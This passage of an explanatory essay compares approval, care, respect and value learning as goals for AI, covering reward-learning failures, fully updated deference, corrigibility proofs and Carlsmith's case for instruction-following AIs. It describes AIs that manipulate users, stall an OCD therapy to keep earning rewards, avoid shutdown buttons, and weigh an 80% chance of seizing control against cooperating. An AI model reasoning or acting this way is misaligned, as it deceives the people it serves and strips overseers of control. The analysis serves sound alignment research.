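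Approval-directed agents and MONA rely on present judgement, one step at a time. This removes the motive to change someone for the sake of a later reward, but some harmful influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets more attention than an honest headline at first but later loses the reader's trust. A system that considers only the next step picks clickbait every time, whereas a longer horizon makes it possible to account for the lost trust. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

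The most cautious rule Carroll and colleagues consider lets an AI act only if every version of the person that might result would prefer the action to the AI doing nothing. In Bob's case, the only policy this rule permits is doing nothing. A therapy chatbot or tutor could rarely work under such a rule, because much of its purpose is to change people.

Ratings alone aren't enough to tell which changes are acceptable. Suppose Bob hates exercise until he is fit and then loves it. His ratings could be the same as in the conspiracy example, so a rule based only on ratings would have to treat the two cases alike, even though many people would be glad of the push to exercise. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that satisfying people's expressed preferences isn't enough to distinguish an AI that respects their agency from one that gets compliance by shaping what they want.

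This is a better argument for respect than for approval or care, because a respect target at least concerns how a want came about. However, nobody has a definition of manipulation that would distinguish the fitness coach from the conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage without a settled theory to help friends whose wants are changing.

### Means mistaken for ends

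Suppose an assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, the assistant should cook more of them, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. Marklund and colleagues show that common methods of learning a reward confuse these two motives, and that even slight confusion can be disastrous.

Their main example is a cycle with three stages. The agent waits for a long time, does one step of unpleasant work, then receives a large reward and goes back to waiting. It can also stay at the work stage for as long as it chooses. Suppose the waiting lasts 98 steps on average and is worth 0, the work is worth −1 and the reward is worth 100. Completing the cycle then earns an average of 99/100 = 0.99 per step.

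Suppose the learned reward gives the work a value of 5, because people were always pleased to see the agent reach it. Completing the cycle then appears to earn (100 + 5)/100 = 1.05 per step, while staying at the work appears to earn 5. The agent stays there forever, and its true average is −1, the worst possible, even though the learned reward was accurate for the final result and fairly close for everything else.

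The confusion arises because someone who judges a short clip of an agent's behaviour usually considers where the behaviour is leading as well as what has happened so far. If the learning method assumes that they judge only what the clip contains, it assigns a promising moment the value of what would have followed. In an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed on the top rung.

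Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. A human therapist might ask a patient to resist washing their hands for a minute, then for longer periods. If the AI learned to value these short successes, it could keep asking for one minute indefinitely, because a cured patient would stop coming and the rewards would end. Even if people wanted the AI switched off, an AI rewarded for each step towards shutdown would have a reason to keep taking such steps without shutting down.

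A better model of how people compare clips might reduce this confusion of means with ends in value learning, but the confusion may be built into a simple target. People usually want options for what they can do with them, so an AI that maximises empowerment treats a means as an end, which is why it would discourage a couple from having a child. Approval is often a means too, since a user who gives a high rating generally wants more good answers and has little interest in the rating itself. Care avoids the mistake only if its definition of faring well lists things that matter for their own sake, and Hibbard's suggested measures included wealth, which is usually a means.

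### An AI that has finished learning

A value learner leaves the off switch alone because it is unsure what people want, so its reason to do so weakens as it learns more. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the dispute between MIRI, where Yudkowsky works, and CHAI, Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, which favours assistance games. Its example is an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI isn't sure which colour that is, so it has a reason to study people. But it has no doubts about making paperclips, so telling it that nobody wants them won't change its plan. It also doesn't have to let people switch it off to learn more, since it can watch them and then carry on.

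This would matter much less if the AI had learned people's values correctly, but it could become very confident in a wrong conclusion. Suppose the assistant with the business plan considers only two possibilities, that the user wants income or that they want independence, and starts by treating them as equally likely. The user actually wants to run a business with their daughter. If each of the user's choices is twice as likely from someone who wants independence as from someone who wants income, then after ten choices the odds are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1, and the assistant is 99.9% sure of something false. When the user objects, it may dismiss the objection as a lapse of judgement. Bayes' rule can't correct this, because a possibility that starts with a probability of 0 stays at 0.

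*Human Control* (2023) proves that an AI in an assistance game accepts shutdown under four conditions, which together are sufficient:

- The AI's observations tell it the hidden facts on which the person's judgement depends.
- The AI is able to bring about its own shutdown.
- The person never asks for shutdown when carrying on would be better.
- The AI knows everything else that the person can see.

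The list requires a good deal of knowledge, so complete knowledge isn't a problem in itself. But real users make mistakes, and an AI that trusts its own judgement more than theirs has a reason to act without deferring to them, as the off-switch calculation showed.

Designers could add a shutdown button and give the AI a large reward for obeying it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) tests this idea in small examples where the AI has learned the wrong objective. In some of them, the AI avoids situations where anyone can press the button, because doing so reduces its reward very little.

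Defenders of value learning answer that the objection only restates the original task of finding a learning rule that reaches the right answer given enough evidence. Critics respond that they doubt anyone will find such a rule, which is why they wanted AIs to accept correction. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how good the first attempt at value learning is likely to be.

An approval-directed agent has an advantage here because it accepts correction if its overseer would approve of its doing so, even when it knows the overseer's mind perfectly. An AI whose goal is to respect people could treat its own shutdown as their decision. The goal of caring for people gives no such protection, because an AI that is sure it knows what is good for them will see a mistaken correction as a threat to them, as the mother in Hinton's analogy would.

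### Whether preferences are the right thing to learn

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the more basic assumption that preferences represent what people value. A preference is only a ranking of two options. People construct that ranking, often on the spot, from reasons and from values such as honesty or health. An AI that learns only the ranking may be unable to work out what to do when a new option appears.

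People may be unable to rank some options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, with a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither option without thinking the two equally good. Suppose a utility function gives both options a score of 10. If the second country then offers a slightly better flat, its score rises to 10.1, which implies that the person ought to move, but many people would still be torn. Giving each option a single number cannot represent this, so a value learner that scores options this way will find a best option even when the person does not see one.

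Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for some tasks. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they are usually willing to trade price against quality or time, so one number can represent their choice well enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general assistant that helps someone over many years should instead aim to meet the standards of a good assistant. If the person is choosing between two countries, such an assistant doesn't claim to know which is better. It helps the person understand the choice and leaves it to them. It lets their values develop without manipulating them, and it may refuse to harm others on their behalf. The standards should come from agreement among the people the system affects, and different systems could have different standards.

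They point out that developers already do something like this. RLHF raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, which are standards for an assistant, and seldom say what they want for themselves. The proposal would make those standards explicit and open to debate.

It also has some of the earlier difficulties. An AI has to learn from examples what good assistance is, and if the judges see only a blank log, it will learn the wrong lesson. People also disagree about the standards, and a majority vote could settle the disagreement badly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that if most raters are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a system trained on their ratings will be too. They suggest giving more weight to the people the harm affects most.

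"Be a good assistant" is short enough to count as a simple target, though its content is complicated. The objection from the complexity of value applies to goals with a short definition, but less to a goal whose short name stands for something an AI has learned in detail from human writing.

### The best case for a simple target

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, gives a reason to think that an AI doesn't need complete values. Carlsmith wrote the essay shortly before he joined Anthropic, partly in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares. He accepts their claim that an AI with slightly wrong goals for the long-term future would ruin that future if it pursued them hard enough. But he argues that only an AI with unlimited authority over the future needs exactly the right values, and that nobody should build one yet. He thinks developers should instead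 aim for AIs that follow instructions safely, which includes not resisting shutdown or seizing power.

This aim tolerates more error because it depends on motives about actions. Carlsmith compares it to a prohibition on lying. Someone who accepts the prohibition won't lie now, even if refusing means they will tell five lies later, because they aren't trying to minimise the total number of lies. An AI could similarly check whether each action follows its instructions, and comply even when this will lead to it being switched off. An approval-directed agent has much the same structure, and so do the parts of a respect target that forbid lies and secret influence.

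On this view, an AI's motives could be quite strange and still be good enough. Carlsmith compares such an AI to image classifiers, which are reliable enough for many uses even though specially altered pictures fool them in ways that would not fool a person. He also thinks present methods have a better starting point than evolution did. Evolution could not aim people's motives directly at genetic fitness, because people had no concept of it until recently. A language model, however, learns what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean before later training shapes its behaviour.

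Carlsmith doesn't think this makes powerful AI safe. Users will want some AIs to pursue long-term results, such as making money, and a strong planner may find a harmful method that its prohibitions don't quite cover. Strange motives are also harder to predict in new situations. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in AIs that are smarter than people, and would do so only long enough to get their help in finding something better. His argument is strongest for systems of intermediate ability, because people can still restrict their opportunities to do harm.

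Another argument for simple targets is that they may be the only ones engineers know how to install. Engineers can install approval in a limited sense, by rewarding high ratings, but it is much less clear that they know how to install the other targets. Byrnes, who has looked for a reward function that would produce good social motives, regards the problem as unsolved. Even a correct reward doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn the intended goal, as in the case of the agent that ran past the coin.

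A recent proposal makes use of motives that developers didn't intend. Suppose that training leaves an AI wanting high scores from its grader. Developers could give it those scores on every task unless they caught it undermining their control, and add a small bonus for good work. The AI would then have less reason to undermine them, much as a well-fed person has less reason to steal than a starving one.

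Suppose the highest possible score is 1, and the AI expects an average of 0.7 for honest work. If it thinks it has an 80% chance of seizing control and giving itself a score of 1, and would get 0 if it failed, its expected score from seizing control is 0.8, which is higher than 0.7. If developers promise it a score of 1 for cooperating, and it is 95% sure they will keep the promise, its expected score from cooperating is 0.95. The AI then has a reason to seize control only if it thinks its chance of success is above 95%.

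The protection therefore weakens as the AI becomes more powerful, and it fails if the AI doesn't trust the developers. A satisfied AI might also put in less effort. If it also has a more ambitious goal, satisfying the easily satisfied one could leave the ambitious one with more influence. Developers would also first have to find out what the AI wants. When the researcher behind the proposal asked Claude Opus 4.6, the model mostly denied having preferences of its own.

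The proposal best suits a limited wish for approval, which has the advantage over nobler goals of being easy to satisfy with a good score on one task. It doesn't suit care, since there is always somebody else to help, or an AI that has learned human values and wants to realise them as fully as possible.

### The four goals compared

In the table, approval covers both the approval maximiser and the approval-directed agent, which differ on the last three tests.

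| Test | Approval | Care | Respect | Value learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can designers define it? | Yes, once they choose whose approval counts, and when | Only roughly, because "faring well" has several meanings | In part: they can count options but can't yet define manipulation | They can define the method, but it needs assumptions about how choices reflect values |
| Can they measure it? | Ratings, yes; informed approval, no | Only through proxies such as mood or health | Options, in small simulated worlds | Not directly, since the same behaviour fits many goals |
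| What happens when people can be fooled? | The maximiser gains by fooling them; the approval-directed agent goes wrong if the overseer can't see what an action involves | The AI may deceive people for their own good | The goal forbids deception, but a count of options can miss it | The AI draws false conclusions unless it knows what people could see |
| What happens when people can be changed? | The maximiser gains by changing them; the approval-directed agent has no such motive, but may still change them step by step | The AI may make people easier to satisfy, if faring well means being content | The goal forbids secret influence, but has no clear test to tell it from teaching | It depends on which of the person's wants count, and every known rule allows bad influence or is too cautious |
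| Does the AI accept correction? | The maximiser does so only while that earns the best ratings; the approval-directed agent does if its overseer would approve | Only if it thinks the correction is good for people | Yes, if it treats correction as people's decision | Yes, while it is unsure and trusts people's judgement more than its own |
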